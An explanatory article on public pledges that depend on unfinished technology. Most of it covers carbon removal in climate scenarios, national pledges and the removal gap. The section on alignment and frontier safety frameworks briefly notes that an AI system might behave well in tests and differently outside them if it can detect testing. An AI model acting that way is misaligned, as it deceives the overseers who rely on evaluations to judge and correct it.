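# Pledges That Depend on Technologies Not Yet Invented, from Negative Emissions to AI

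## What makes a pledge depend on technology that does not yet exist?

A technology-dependent pledge is a public commitment that its maker can keep only if someone invents a technology or greatly improves an existing one. Most examples come from climate policy. Most large economies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to "net zero" around the middle of this century, and many of their plans rely on industries that today consist of a few small plants. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence have made similar promises since 2023, when they began to publish policies on how they would keep increasingly capable systems safe.

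A pledge depends on technology that does not yet exist when the pledger's own effort cannot guarantee the result because the necessary technology is not yet available. An ambitious pledge does not always meet this condition. A city that promises an all-electric bus fleet by 2035, for example, can order the buses now if it finds the money. An airline that promises net-zero flights by 2050 needs either a clean fuel that no supplier can yet sell in the necessary volume at an affordable price, or a way to remove its flights' carbon dioxide from the air.

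Such a pledge has four parts: the promised result and its date, the present activity that the pledge allows to continue, the assumed technology, and what the pledge requires if the technology fails. For the airline, these are net-zero flights in 2050, flying on kerosene until then, the clean fuel, and usually nothing. Companies and governments advertise the result and the date, but the other parts determine how much harm a failure does and who bears it. If the airline grounded its jets until the fuel arrived, only the airline would be hurt if it never did. Because the jets keep flying, they add carbon dioxide to the air each year, and if the pledge attaches no consequence to failure, the harm falls on whoever suffers the warming.

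### Net zero and the carbon budget

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends on the total people have ever emitted, rather than on emissions in a given year. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations scientific body, estimated in 2021 that every trillion tonnes emitted causes about 0.45 °C of warming. A temperature limit therefore limits how much more people can emit, an amount called the carbon budget. Once the budget is used up, adding more carbon dioxide to the air pushes warming past the limit.

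*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) defines net emissions as gross emissions minus gross removals, so the two are equal at net zero. A country that emits 100 units today could get there by cutting to 15 and removing 15. Planners call those last 15 residual emissions, which remain at the target date because they seem too hard or too costly to eliminate. The usual candidates are methane from cattle, nitrous oxide from fertiliser, and emissions from cement kilns and long flights. Physics does not determine this list, and a government that declares more of its emissions too hard to cut is also promising more removal. In the cost-effective scenarios that Edwards and colleagues assessed, emission cuts account for at least 80 percent of the reduction needed to reach net zero carbon dioxide, and removal accounts for the rest.

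Carbon dioxide removal (CDR, or "negative emissions") means taking the gas out of the air and storing it durably. Conventional removal uses forests and soils. Novel removal covers newer methods, two of which recur throughout climate plans:

- Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow. An operator burns or processes them for energy, captures the carbon dioxide that comes off, and buries it, so that carbon moves from the air into rock and the plant sells power or fuel along the way.
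- Direct air carbon capture and storage (DACCS). Fans draw air over a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, heat or another treatment releases the gas in concentrated form, and pumps send it underground. Only about one molecule in 2,300 of ordinary air is carbon dioxide, which is why the process needs so much equipment and energy per tonne.

A coal plant with carbon capture belongs on neither list. At best it adds no carbon dioxide to the air, whereas BECCS and DACCS remove carbon dioxide already there. Plans sometimes don't distinguish between preventing emissions and removing carbon dioxide.

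Removal also makes overshoot possible, in which the temperature passes a limit for a time and later returns below it. An overshoot plan exceeds the carbon budget and relies on removing the excess later, on a far larger scale than anyone now performs. Computer models that search for the cheapest route to a target brought this idea into climate plans.

### Three grades of missing technology

"Technology that does not yet exist" can mean at least three things, and a pledge carries quite different risks under each.

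In the mildest case, the technology works and somebody operates it, but it is far too small or too costly. BECCS and DACCS are examples. Edwards and colleagues report that novel methods supply about one in every thousand tonnes removed today, nearly all of it from BECCS and biochar (charcoal that locks up plant carbon in soil). Expected costs across all removal methods run from under $10 to over $1,000 a tonne, and for most methods the upper estimate exceeds $200, well above current carbon prices. The chemistry is settled, but these methods still need cheaper facilities, places to build them and, above all, customers, since few people will pay to have a tonne of carbon dioxide buried.

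A technology can work and be on sale, yet still not be widely used by the date a pledge assumes. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, keeps a catalogue of 640 energy technologies and rates each on a scale from concept through prototype and demonstration to commercial availability and wide use. In *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), the IEA counted around 115 technologies that are on sale but that hardly anyone has adopted. Almost 80 of them had been on sale for more than five years. Only a fifth of the technologies already on sale in 2020 have since moved up the scale, compared with about 40 percent of the pre-commercial designs in the catalogue. The IEA also reported, in a review of recent energy innovation, that several first-of-their-kind direct air capture and clean steel projects needed emergency funding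 or cut jobs while still under construction.

A harder case is a technology that exists only as a prototype. Someone has shown that it works at small scale, but nobody knows whether it will work at full scale. In 2021, for example, a steelmaker first produced fossil-free steel using only hydrogen from electrolysis, with the industrial-scale demonstration still to come. The IEA's *Clean Energy Innovation* lists LEDs and lithium-ion batteries among the fastest examples in energy, and they took between 10 and 30 years to go from first prototype to mass market. A government that in 2026 relies on a new prototype for 2050 is therefore assuming that it will develop about as fast as these technologies did, and the government will still have to build the plants.

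In the hardest case, no method is known, so nobody can estimate what the technology will cost or when it will be ready. Money pays for construction in the other cases, but here it pays for research that may not find a method by the pledge's deadline.

### How much of a 2050 target hangs on unfinished technology

The best-known attempt to quantify this dependence came from the IEA in 2021. The British presidency of that year's UN climate summit had asked the agency what limiting warming to 1.5 °C would mean for the energy sector, and its modellers worked backwards from net zero in 2050 to see what would have to happen. The resulting scenario isn't binding, but it shows how much any government that promises net zero by 2050 is relying on other people's inventions.

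The IEA estimated in 2021 that 46 percent of the carbon dioxide savings in 2050 would come from technologies that had not yet passed the demonstration stage. The share was higher in heavy industry and long-distance transport. To reach the market by 2030, these technologies would need to go from first prototype to sale 20 percent faster on average than the fastest energy technologies of the past.

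Around the time that report appeared, John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, told the BBC that half of the coming emissions cuts would have to come from technologies "we don't yet have". Grist's *New IEA report spells out what it'll take* recounts how the remark revived an old dispute over whether solar panels, batteries and heat pumps could be enough on their own. Much of that dispute depends on the grades above. Kerry's remark could be taken to mean inventions nobody has made, which would be an exaggeration. The IEA's half consisted of technologies that existed as prototypes and demonstration plants, though depending on those is still worrying.

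Two years later the agency revised the figure down to about 35 percent. The IEA's *Reaching net zero emissions demands faster innovation* attributes the fall to progress, including the first sales of electric cars with sodium-ion batteries and cement companies' decisions to pay for commercial-scale carbon capture. It also lists disappointments, including solid-state batteries, fuel-cell cars and carbon capture at power stations, which was moving more slowly than forecasters had projected a few years before. The article puts nearly all of the gap in the two milder grades. On this analysis, reaching net zero energy emissions by 2050 does not necessarily require a new scientific discovery comparable to that of solar power or batteries.

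The 35 percent figure applies only to 2050. In the near term, according to the IEA's *Advancing Clean Energy Demonstration Projects*, technologies and measures already available can deliver almost all the reductions. The need for unfinished technology therefore justifies starting research early but not postponing cuts. An IEA figure from 2020, also 35 percent, measured the share of cumulative savings over the decades of a transition, so their match is not evidence that nothing changed in between.

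Since then the dependence has shifted to bringing warming back below 1.5 °C, which is possible only with carbon removal technologies that remain unproven at large scale. The updated scenario in the IEA's *Acting now to limit overshoot*, from 2025, treats passing 1.5 °C as inevitable. In that scenario, warming passes 1.5 °C around 2030, peaks at about 1.65 °C near 2050 and falls back below 1.5 °C by 2100. The 2026 update, described in the IEA's *Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE)*, puts warming in 2050 at just below 1.7 °C and keeps it above 1.5 °C for several decades.

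Undoing 0.2 °C of warming at the earlier ratio of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes would take about 440 billion tonnes of net removal, or less if cutting methane provides some of the cooling. That is more than eleven years of the world's energy-related emissions at the 2024 rate of 38 billion tonnes a year, and the work of removal would fall mostly on people who are now children. The agency adds that faster cuts over the next two decades would reduce the amount to be removed.

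### Australia's unnamed breakthroughs

A national plan from the same year went further and left part of the technology blank. On 26 October 2021, days before the climate summit in Glasgow, Prime Minister Scott Morrison's government adopted a target of net zero by 2050 and published its route there, the Australian Government's *Australia’s Long-Term Emissions Reduction Plan* (2021). A chart in the summary divides the journey into pieces, each as a percentage of 2005 emissions:

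| Source of the reduction | Share of 2005 emissions |
|---|---|
| Already achieved by 2020 | 20% |
| Priority technologies such as clean hydrogen, energy storage and carbon capture | 40% |
| Global technology trends | 15% |
| Offsets at home and abroad | 10–20% |
| Further technology breakthroughs | 15% |

The parts of the plan add up to 100 percent with offsets at the bottom of their range. The country had already achieved 20 points of the reduction, so the 15 points assigned to breakthroughs make up nearly a fifth of the remaining 80. The government's own modelling reached only an 85 percent reduction.

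The plan would not shut down any coal or gas production, and the government expected both export industries to continue beyond 2050. If the breakthroughs failed to appear, ministers would "review and refine" the plan every five years. Morrison declined to put the target into law, Fortune (2021) reported, and the plan included no pollution tax or specific emissions limits.

The government argued that solar panels and batteries had repeatedly become cheaper than forecasters expected, so a plan that assigned every tonne in 2021 might lock in expensive choices that better technology would soon make pointless. A 30-year plan should leave some room for surprises. But solar cells were already on sale while their price fell, so anyone could plot the trend and extend it, which is impossible for an unnamed breakthrough. The plan mentions some emerging candidates, such as feed supplements that reduce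 methane from livestock, but it does not specify how much of the missing 15 percent any of them would provide.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that grades national targets, rated Australia's target "Poor". It found in *Australia* (2022) that the plan's scenarios cut emissions by 66 to 85 percent at most, and that the plan's discussion of offsets included carbon capture and storage, which is not an offset.

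The plan did not last long after Morrison lost the election of May 2022. The new Labor government wrote net zero by 2050 and a 43 percent cut by 2030 into the Climate Change Act of that year. The act also set an emissions budget for 2021 to 2030 and requires the minister to report to Parliament every year, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Australian Government releases 2035 target and other national climate policy updates*. A new Net Zero Plan followed in 2025. The law had changed much more than the reliance on technology. The plan's five priorities, as recorded in Climate Change Laws of the World's *Net Zero Plan* (2025), include accelerating new technologies and scaling up net carbon removals.

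On 13 November 2025 Morrison's party, the Liberal Party of Australia, by then in opposition, dropped its commitment to net zero by 2050, as Business News' *Liberals scrap net zero in long-awaited climate plan* (2025) reported. In a statement, the party called net zero "a welcome outcome, if achieved through technology, choice and voluntary markets". In 2021 it had presented technology as the way to keep the commitment, but by 2025 it was treating technology as one of the conditions for welcoming net zero.

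### Alignment on the same scale

In AI the missing technology is alignment, meaning the ability to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and to show that it does. Developers already have a partial method, in which people or other AI models rate a system's answers and training adjusts the system toward answers that earn high ratings. This works well enough to sell products, but it assumes that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and that assumption weakens as systems take on work that their overseers cannot check. Showing that a system is aligned is a separate problem, because a system that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it, particularly if it can detect that it is being tested.

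Alignment therefore falls into more than one grade. Methods for shaping a chatbot's everyday behaviour are already in use, but no known method would give the assurance the definition requires for systems more capable than the people supervising them. Some researchers have run small experiments in which weaker supervisors oversee stronger models. They regard these as prototypes and would put the problem one grade lower. However, the experimenters could check the answers, so the experiments did not test the case that matters, in which nobody can check them.

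AI developers make such pledges mainly in frontier safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. A typical clause is an if-then commitment that the developer will stop work if a model reaches a specified ability before specified safeguards are in place. Some of the safeguards at the upper levels depend on unfinished alignment research.

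An if-then commitment has all four parts, but its deadline is unusual. A climate pledge falls due in a fixed year, whereas an if-then commitment falls due when a model crosses a capability threshold, and the developer moves toward that threshold by building more capable models, which the pledge allows. Nobody can calculate, as the IEA did for 2050, how much of the promised result depends on the missing technology, because nobody has found a unit for safety comparable to tonnes of carbon.

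## How did carbon removal that barely existed enter climate plans?

Carbon removal entered climate plans through integrated assessment models, computer models that search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Around 2005, a few research teams added bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to their models. Within ten years, nearly every published pathway to 2 °C used it, although hardly anyone had built a plant. This reliance came from how modellers set up the calculation, the core of which is simple enough to work through by hand.

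### How a model arrives at a pathway

An integrated assessment model represents the world's economy, energy system and land use as a large set of equations. The IPCC's 2014 assessment includes about 30 such models, most from Europe, the United States and Japan, according to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC. The models differ a good deal, but many search for the lowest cost.

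The modeller first sets a carbon budget, for instance 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for the rest of the century. The modeller then lists the available technologies, such as wind turbines, nuclear plants and BECCS, and assumes a cost for each and usually a limit on how fast it can grow. The modeller also sets a discount rate, the percentage by which a cost counts for less for each year it lies in the future. A program called a solver then looks for the combination of technologies that meets the budget at the lowest total discounted cost. The result is a pathway, which gives the amount of each technology in each period and the carbon price that would bring about that mix.

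If removal is an option, a tonne emitted in 2030 can come out of the air in 2075, and the total in 2100 is the same as if nobody had emitted it. Cumulative emissions can therefore exceed the carbon budget earlier in the century, as long as removal brings the total back within the budget by 2100.

Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and that removing a tonne 45 years from now will cost $200. The solver converts the later cost into today's money by dividing it by (1 + r)^45, where r is the discount rate. At 5 percent the divisor is about 9, so the later removal counts as about $22 and waiting looks far cheaper than cutting now. At 1 percent the divisor is only about 1.6, so the removal counts as about $128 and cutting now is cheaper. Waiting becomes the cheaper option once the rate rises just above 1.5 percent, even though the technology and its price stay the same.

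The usual defence of the higher rate holds only if somebody invests $22 at 5 percent, which would grow to about $200 in 45 years and pay for the removal.

Now suppose that removal fails half the time and that the buyer pays only if it works. At 5 percent the expected bill for removal falls to about $11. In the other half of cases the tonne stays in the air and does harm, whose present value we can call H. Waiting is then cheaper only if

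11 + 0.5 × H < 100,

which means that H must be below about $178. Anyone who puts the harm higher than that should cut now, even though removal looks very cheap in today's money. If the buyer had to pay whether or not the removal worked, the threshold would be about $155.

The discount rate also lowers the present value of the harm, because the harm lies in the future too. At 5 percent, damage of almost $1,600 in the 45th year counts as only $178 today. The example leaves out the damage the tonne does during its 45 years in the air, which later removal cannot undo.

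Most of the models behind climate plans leave out H. Anderson and Peters noted in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016) that these models often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies. In the example, that means setting the chance of failure at zero, which leaves only the $22 and the $100 to compare.

The discount rate also matters a great deal in a full-sized model. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) reports 168 runs of WITCH, a model that also supplied scenarios for IPCC reports. The runs varied the carbon budget, the discount rate (from 1 to 8 percent) and the available removal technologies (none, BECCS alone, or BECCS and direct air capture). The table gives the results for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes with both technologies available.

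| | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year of net zero carbon dioxide | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot of the carbon budget | 46% | 16% |

The last row means that at 5 percent, the world must remove about 460 billion tonnes more than it emits late in the century, compared with about 160 billion at 2 percent. That 300-billion-tonne difference is nearly eight years of the world's energy-related emissions at the 2024 rate.

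Net zero arrives later at the lower rate because early cuts leave more of the carbon budget unspent, so emissions can fall to zero more gradually and do not need to go far below it afterwards. A net-zero date is therefore a poor guide to a plan's ambition, since an early date can go with weak cuts now and heavy removal later.

The discount rate matters more when a model includes more removal technologies. Each extra percentage point on the rate raised the overshoot by 5.7 points when BECCS was the only removal technology and by 11.7 points when the model also had direct air capture.

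Modellers typically use discount rates of 5 to 6 percent, in line with market interest rates, whereas surveys of experts point to 2 or 3 percent for long-term public problems. A power company deciding whether to build a wind farm faces something like the market rate, so a model meant to predict investment needs to use it. But how much weight to give people in 2080 is an ethical question that can't be settled by looking at market rates. Emmerling and colleagues observe that in practice the models use one rate both to predict investment and to weigh the interests of future generations. They argue for the lower rate, because future generations will bear most of the damage from climate change and the pathways usually leave that damage out.

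### From Swedish paper mills to the IPCC

A solver can only choose carbon removal if someone has included it as an option. Carbon Brief's *Timeline*, a 2016 history of BECCS based on interviews with the scientists involved, begins with the Swedish paper industry. In 2000 Kenneth Möllersten, a PhD student in Stockholm, was studying how pulp and paper mills could profit from the trade in emission permits planned under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Engineers were already working on capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and Möllersten realized that a mill running on wood could do the same and so remove carbon dioxide from the air. The mill could then sell negative emissions as well as electricity and heat.

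Michael Obersteiner, a scientist at an international research institute in Austria, heard Möllersten present the idea in Cambridge in April 2001. The accepted climate target was then a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million, and Obersteiner was annoyed that it was set there only because the models could not go any lower. The two of them and several colleagues wrote a short paper in two weeks, and *Science* published it that year. In it, they suggested that the technique could avoid or remove more than 500 billion tonnes of carbon (over 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) over the century.

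The paper proposed BECCS as a backstop. Governments would plan to meet an ambitious target without it but prepare it in case the climate reacted worse than expected. Obersteiner later told Carbon Brief that the concept had been "unfortunately misused" in ordinary scenarios, because the models produce a single outcome per run and leave no room for managing risk. David Keith, who was developing the same idea at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 2001 that modest use of biomass could repair some environmental damage but that growing energy crops on a large scale would not.

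Modelling teams adopted BECCS around 2005 to produce scenarios with better odds of staying below 2 °C. According to Detlef van Vuuren, a modeller at PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, new estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide had shown that the lowest scenarios then available gave at best an even chance. Van Vuuren's team published two lower scenarios in 2007. One limited the extra heating of the planet to 2.9 watts per square metre without negative emissions, and the other used negative emissions to reach 2.6.

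An IPCC expert meeting that year selected the lower pathway for research on climate impacts, naming it RCP2.6. Most other teams then tried to reproduce it with their own models and added negative emissions to do so. Because RCP2.6 was compatible with the 2 °C goal, it also became a favourite in policy negotiations, though *Scenarios* records that scientists checked it before approving it.

### Five phases of promised technology

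Climate plans relied on promised technologies before BECCS. McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, divide the history of international climate targets into five phases. In each phase, governments and scientists stated the goal in a new way, and a new set of technologies was promised as the means to meet it.

| Phase and summit | How the goal was stated | Technology promised | What came of it |
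|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation (Rio, 1992) | Stable concentrations at a safe level | Energy efficiency, forest sinks, nuclear power | Britain's nuclear revival added one plant |
| Percentage cuts (Kyoto, 1997) | Emissions down by a set share by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture on fossil-fuel plants | Some countries switched fuels; carbon capture got little further than research facilities |
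| Concentrations (Copenhagen, 2009) | A ceiling such as 450 ppm | Mainly carbon capture on fossil-fuel plants, with BECCS appearing in models | Negligible construction |
| Cumulative budgets (Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012) | A total number of tonnes | Negative emissions, mostly BECCS | Negligible construction |
| Temperatures (Paris, 2015) | A limit of 2 °C or 1.5 °C | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal | Unproven at scale in 2020 |

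On this account, each technology started as a way to make the target cheaper to meet. Governments then delayed other measures until the target could not be met without the technology. Carbon capture on coal plants went through the same cycle before BECCS did. It was used in models to justify a slower move away from coal, few companies built it, and some governments approved new fossil-fuel plants on the grounds that operators could fit the equipment later.

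How the target was stated helped decide which technology came next. Once negotiators and scientists counted the goal in total tonnes, removal became a natural tool, since a tonne taken out cancels a tonne put in. By then emissions had risen so far that later removal was almost the only way for the models to reach the target. BECCS was also easier for modellers to represent than other kinds of removal. McLaren and Markusson conclude that a technology's success in climate plans depended less on its likely effect on the climate than on how easily it fitted the models and the current form of the target. They expected that if politicians kept asking for 1.5 °C scenarios, modellers would have little choice but to add solar radiation management, which means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth.

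They call these options "technologies of prevarication" but do not allege a plot. They think scientists and modellers mostly made the promises in good faith, and that the delay became visible only in hindsight.

The history is more convincing about how the promises arose than about what they caused. Most of its national examples are British, and a sequence of events cannot show that governments would have cut emissions more without the promise of carbon capture or BECCS. The history also barely covers wind and solar power, which grew and became much cheaper. Including them would weaken the impression that promised technologies always disappoint.

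### How far the pathways relied on removal

By the time of the IPCC's 2014 assessment, most scenarios consistent with keeping warming below 2 °C relied on carbon removal. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) examined 116 such scenarios and found that in 101 of them, the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits in the second half of the century. *Research priorities for negative emissions* (Fuss, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reported that 104 used bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). This count is higher because a scenario can use BECCS only to offset remaining emissions, without reaching net negative emissions.

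The 2 °C scenarios called for bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to remove between 2 and 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. The whole ocean was absorbing about 9 billion tonnes a year when the scenarios were produced. Over the century, the planned removal often came to about 1,000 billion tonnes, which roughly doubled the carbon budget. In a 2014 article, Fuss and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether there was enough land to grow energy crops alongside food and who would pay for an untested technology. They also noted that the land and the ocean, which have absorbed much of the carbon dioxide people have emitted, will release some of it again if removal lowers the amount in the air. Undoing an overshoot can therefore take more removal than the size of the overshoot suggests.

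But they did not recommend dropping the idea, because every pathway without negative emissions was substantially more expensive and some emissions would remain in any case. They wanted a large research programme to find out quickly how safe it was to rely on negative emissions.

Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters, a co-author of the 2014 article, were harsher in *Science* ten months after the Paris Agreement. They reported that the 2 °C scenarios typically assumed energy crops on one to two times the area of India, and that many assumed a mature, large-scale BECCS industry as early as 2030, although only one large demonstration plant existed. Anderson and Peters attributed the popularity of BECCS to the mechanism in the worked example, in which models assume the technology will work and give less weight to later costs.

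Anderson and Peters mainly argued that governments take a large risk if they ease off on cuts now because they expect removal later. If removal works as the models assume, the result is a small, temporary overshoot. If it does not, the world has used up its carbon budget and heads for a much higher temperature, and poor communities that emitted little suffer most. Anderson and Peters called this an "unjust and high-stakes gamble" and rejected the description of removal as an insurance policy. They supported research and even deployment, but wanted governments to plan their cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale. In the example, that means setting the chance of failure at 100 percent, so waiting is worthwhile only if the harm from a tonne is below the $100 cost of cutting it.

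A group of scientists led by Klaus Lackner objected in a letter, which Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints with the reply. They argued that Anderson and Peters had no evidence that faith in removal was delaying cuts. In their view, countries were failing to act because each hoped to benefit from the others' efforts, and ruling out removal would not change that. They compared removal to throwing a life-preserver to a drowning person, which may not save them but is better than doing nothing. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on future removal is more like letting someone jump into a torrent while promising a rescue technology that nobody has developed yet. As evidence of delay, they pointed out that scenarios without negative emissions burn considerably less fossil fuel.

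That evidence shows less than they suggested, because it comes from the scenarios themselves. Like the worked example, it shows that a solver will postpone emissions cuts when removal is available, but not that ministers will do the same. This objection doesn't affect their argument about risk, which depends only on what happens if governments do postpone cuts and removal then fails.

### "Scenarios are not forecasts"

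Modellers reply to this criticism that scenarios are conditional. A scenario shows the cheapest way to meet a climate target if the world wanted to meet it and certain technologies were available at certain prices. It does not predict that anyone will build the plants, and it does not advise relying on them. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which summarises the newest generation of scenarios for climate research, describes scenarios as tools for exploring how the climate and society might develop. In a 2019 debate with Anderson, which MR Online reposted, Jessica Jewell defended the models for showing what drives climate change and how large a transformation is necessary. Anderson answered that models built around small adjustments to market prices were the wrong tool for a change that has to be immediate and radical.

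Several modellers had also warned against relying on removal. Van Vuuren and Massimo Tavoni, whose teams produce such scenarios, co-wrote the 2016 paper with Fuss and others, which said that negative emissions should not be an alternative to deep near-term cuts. PBL's *Nature Energy* article, a summary of another paper, noted that nearly all 2 °C scenarios used these technologies while investment in them stayed small, and called for open discussion among policymakers.

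The reply is correct about any single scenario but works less well for the whole collection. If 104 of 116 scenarios include BECCS, a policymaker who looks through them will reasonably conclude that there is no other way. The collection leaves out model runs that find no solution, so the shortage of scenarios without removal may be due as much to the models' limits as to real-world ones. *Scenarios* notes that the models represent new technology better than changes in how people live, and that hardly any of them consider economies that stop growing.

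People also tend to drop the caveats when they use someone else's scenario. Experts told researchers to use the full range of the IPCC's six 1992 scenarios, but many picked a single high-emission one as their baseline.

### Scenarios that limit removal

Scenarios relied on carbon removal partly because of a design choice that modellers could change. In *A new scenario logic for the Paris Agreement long-term temperature goal*, Rogelj and colleagues (2019) traced the heavy net removal to scenarios that minimise cost over the whole century without limiting peak warming. Such a scenario only has to meet its target in 2100, so it can overshoot in 2060 without penalty.

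Rogelj and his colleagues proposed that modellers specify a pathway by three choices: the date of net zero, the total emissions up to that date, and the amount of net removal afterwards. The first two largely fix the peak temperature. The third determines whether the temperature then stays level or declines. The modeller therefore has to choose the amount of net removal openly, whereas previously the solver determined it. In a guest post for Carbon Brief, Rogelj argued that many complaints about the models are really about how people had designed the scenarios.

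Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020) tested the point with two models in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* and found that the amount of net-negative emissions depends largely on how the modeller writes the target into the model. The co-authors included Peters, one of the 2016 critics, and Christian Azar, whose team was among the first to put BECCS into a model.

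A limit on the peak also weakens the effect of the discount rate. A high rate can still push cuts towards the end of the budget period, but the solver can no longer exceed the budget and remove the excess decades later. Cuts therefore have to come sooner, and so does the expense that removal let earlier scenarios postpone.

Even with these changes, climate plans still include carbon removal, especially plans for the 1.5 °C limit. In the IPCC's 2018 report on that limit, 81 of 90 scenarios relied on negative emissions, according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. The pathways consistent with 1.5 °C used between zero and 8 billion tonnes of BECCS a year by 2050, but those without BECCS required very fast emissions cuts from 2018 on. Emissions have not fallen that fast, so the IEA's recent scenarios rely on removal to bring temperatures back down after they overshoot the limit.

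## How much removal is promised, and how much happens?

Governments have promised far less removal than the scenarios use, and nearly all removal today comes from forests. The fullest count is *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, whose third edition came out in June 2026.

### Present removal

People remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, roughly 5 percent of what they emit. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) attributes almost all of it to new and regrowing forests, and 55 percent of it to China, the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Russia combined.

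The figure is an average for 2014 to 2023. It comes from models, because measurements alone cannot separate growth due to tree planting from the extra growth that rising carbon dioxide causes everywhere. Smith and colleagues try to count only the planting and regrowth. Their three models give estimates from 1.8 to 2.6 billion tonnes and leave out fires and droughts, so the true amount is probably lower. The amount removed has hardly changed since the mid-2010s.

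Novel methods removed about 2.04 million tonnes in 2025. The table gives the main ones.

| Method | Tonnes removed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biochar | 1,460,000 |
| BECCS | 510,000 |
| Burying plant material | 50,000 |
| Enhanced weathering (spreading crushed rock that reacts with carbon dioxide) | 3,800 |
| DACCS | 1,500 |

Some of this is not new removal. About 970,000 tonnes of the biochar figure came from wood, and the trees had absorbed most of that carbon in earlier years, so the producers moved it from one store to another. Without that wood, novel methods removed 1.07 million tonnes from the air in 2025, which the world's energy system emits in about 15 minutes.

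### Finding a promise in a vague document

Hardly any government promises a specific amount of carbon removal. Under the Paris Agreement, each country files a climate pledge for the coming decade, called a nationally determined contribution, and many also file a long-term strategy that runs to about 2050. Most of these documents set a target for net emissions, but few governments say how much of the target they will meet by cutting emissions and how much by removing carbon.

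Analysts therefore have to infer the removal. Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Annex* how they do this for 2030 and 2035. They look for any official figure for a country's net land emissions in the target year and compare it with the average for 2014 to 2023. They then split the net figure into emissions and removals by assuming that the past ratio holds. For example, if a country's forests and soils absorbed three tonnes for every tonne its land released, they assume that this will still be true in 2030. Where the documents give no role to land or to novel methods, they assume no increase in removal.

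The results depend heavily on what each government publishes. Australia's pledges do not state the role of removal, so the team used software to read numbers off a graph in a government adviser's report. China promises a forest stock, measured as timber volume, of 24 billion cubic metres by 2035. Converting that into carbon would imply that its forests will absorb less than they do now, but its separate targets for forest area imply more, and the team left China's increase out. Indonesia's 2025 pledge starts from land emissions of 221 million tonnes in 2019, but the inventory it submitted less than a year earlier gives 819 million for the same year.

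### The gap in tonnes

*The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) compares total pledges with scenarios that bring warming back to 1.5 °C by 2100. The scenario figures are medians, in billions of tonnes a year.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in national pledges | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Removal in the scenarios | 2.9 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| Gap (from unrounded figures) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

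Most of the removal in the top row is already happening. Countries have promised to add about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2050, roughly a fifth of the increase of about 6.5 billion that the scenarios require.

Even so, the comparison favours governments. Lamb and colleagues used the most ambitious version of each pledge and chose scenarios in which the world starts cutting emissions sharply at once, with gross emissions falling 38 percent between 2025 and 2035. Emissions are not falling that fast. Lamb and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, they stopped counting its net-zero target, which widened the 2050 gap by about 0.7 billion tonnes.

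They also estimated the effect of delaying ambitious cuts by ten years while still aiming for 1.5 °C. Median removal between 2023 and 2100 rises from 841 to 1,005 billion tonnes. Conventional removal barely changes (405 billion tonnes without the delay, 398 with it) because land for trees is limited. Novel removal rises from 380 to 577 billion tonnes, so novel methods supply almost all of the extra removal. The world also spends 68 years above 1.5 °C instead of 55.

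This extra removal comes after 2050, so the 2050 column does not show it. According to Carbon Brief's *The current state of 'carbon dioxide removal' around the world* (2026), the delayed scenario has 7 billion tonnes of removal in 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in the prompt one, but 23.6 billion in 2100, compared with 15.3 billion. Today's pledges would therefore look closer to sufficient in 2050 if measured against the delayed scenario, even though it requires much more removal later. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in any single year is a limited guide to warming.

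### Eight governments out of seventeen

In *Carbon dioxide removal in the G20 pledges* (October 2025), Lamb, Reynolds and colleagues reviewed the pledges that the G20 group of large economies had filed with the United Nations by the end of September. They assessed 17 members, counting the European Union as one. Only eight had given enough information to judge how much removal they were planning.

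Together, the eight pledges imply removing 214 to 265 million tonnes a year by 2030 on top of about 2 billion. Indonesia's share equals more than half of that increase, but according to the review, it is unclear how much of its plan is removal and how much is reduced deforestation. Japan, South Korea and Türkiye expect their land to absorb less than it does now. Only Britain gave a figure for novel methods, 3 to 5 million tonnes a year by 2030 and 13 to 23 million by 2035. Even 3 million tonnes is more than the whole world removed with those methods in 2025.

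For the 2026 assessment, Lebling and colleagues added estimates for Australia, Brazil and Mexico and withdrew the one for China, bringing the total to ten. Some of the improvement is real, because Brazil had published a national plan with figures for each sector.

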